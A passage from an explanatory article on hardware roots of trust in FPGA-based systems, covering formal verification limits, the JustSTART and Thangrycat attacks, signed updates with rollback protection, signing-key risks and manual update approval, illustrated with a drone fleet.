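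Formal verification can rule out whole classes of error. MacDonald and colleagues cite DICE\*, a formally verified implementation of DICE key derivation, so a proof is feasible for at least part of a root of trust. The difficulty is choosing what to prove. A proof that the RSA circuit verifies signatures correctly would not have prevented JustSTART, because the attack avoids that circuit. The designer would have had to prove that the chip never starts a design that hasn't passed the signature check. Even that proof would hold only if the logic gates work normally, which they may not do when the voltage drops.

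### The update dilemma

Bugs in a root of trust are permanent if it can't be changed, as Starbleed and JustSTART show, but an attacker may be able to change one that isn't fixed.

Secure boot on Cisco's routers relied on a rewritable FPGA as the root of trust. In 2019, researchers disclosed a flaw called Thangrycat. According to Watson, a separate software bug gave them remote control of the router's operating system, and the update program didn't authenticate new FPGA bitstreams. An attacker could therefore remotely make lasting malicious changes to both the FPGA and the router's software, the kind of attack that hardware-rooted trust is meant to stop.

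The usual compromise is a small fixed part that accepts only signed updates. It also needs rollback protection, because the drone's faulty version 3 still has a valid signature. The chip stores a minimum version number that can only increase, and accepts version $v$ under this rule:

$$\text{signature valid}\quad\text{and}\quad v\ge v_{\min}$$

The chip should raise the minimum to 4 only after version 4 has started successfully. Otherwise, a failed update could leave the drone with no version it is allowed to run. Once the minimum is 4, the company can't go back to version 3. If version 4 turns out to be worse, the company has to release the old code again as version 5.

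Signed updates also make the maker's signing key a target. Someone who steals it can sign a rigged circuit for the whole fleet. If the chip accepts any higher version number, the thief could also choose one so large that the chip would refuse every later genuine update. The maker can reduce these risks by requiring two people to approve each release and by limiting how far one update can raise the minimum version number the chip accepts.

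The fixed part still can't be repaired, so it should do as little as possible. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2023) recommend this approach, with reconfigurable logic for the rest. Ender and colleagues mention a design that follows this idea by making the bitstream decryption replaceable. But the replaceable part depends on the chip's built-in authentication, which JustSTART bypassed. Keeping the fixed part small reduces the number of permanent bugs and makes a full proof more realistic, but the signature check has to stay in it.

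A drone company could also require someone at the depot to press a switch before the root of trust accepts an update, so that malware couldn't start one remotely. Updating 10,000 drones at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours of work, which is too much for routine releases but probably acceptable for a rare correction to the root of trust.
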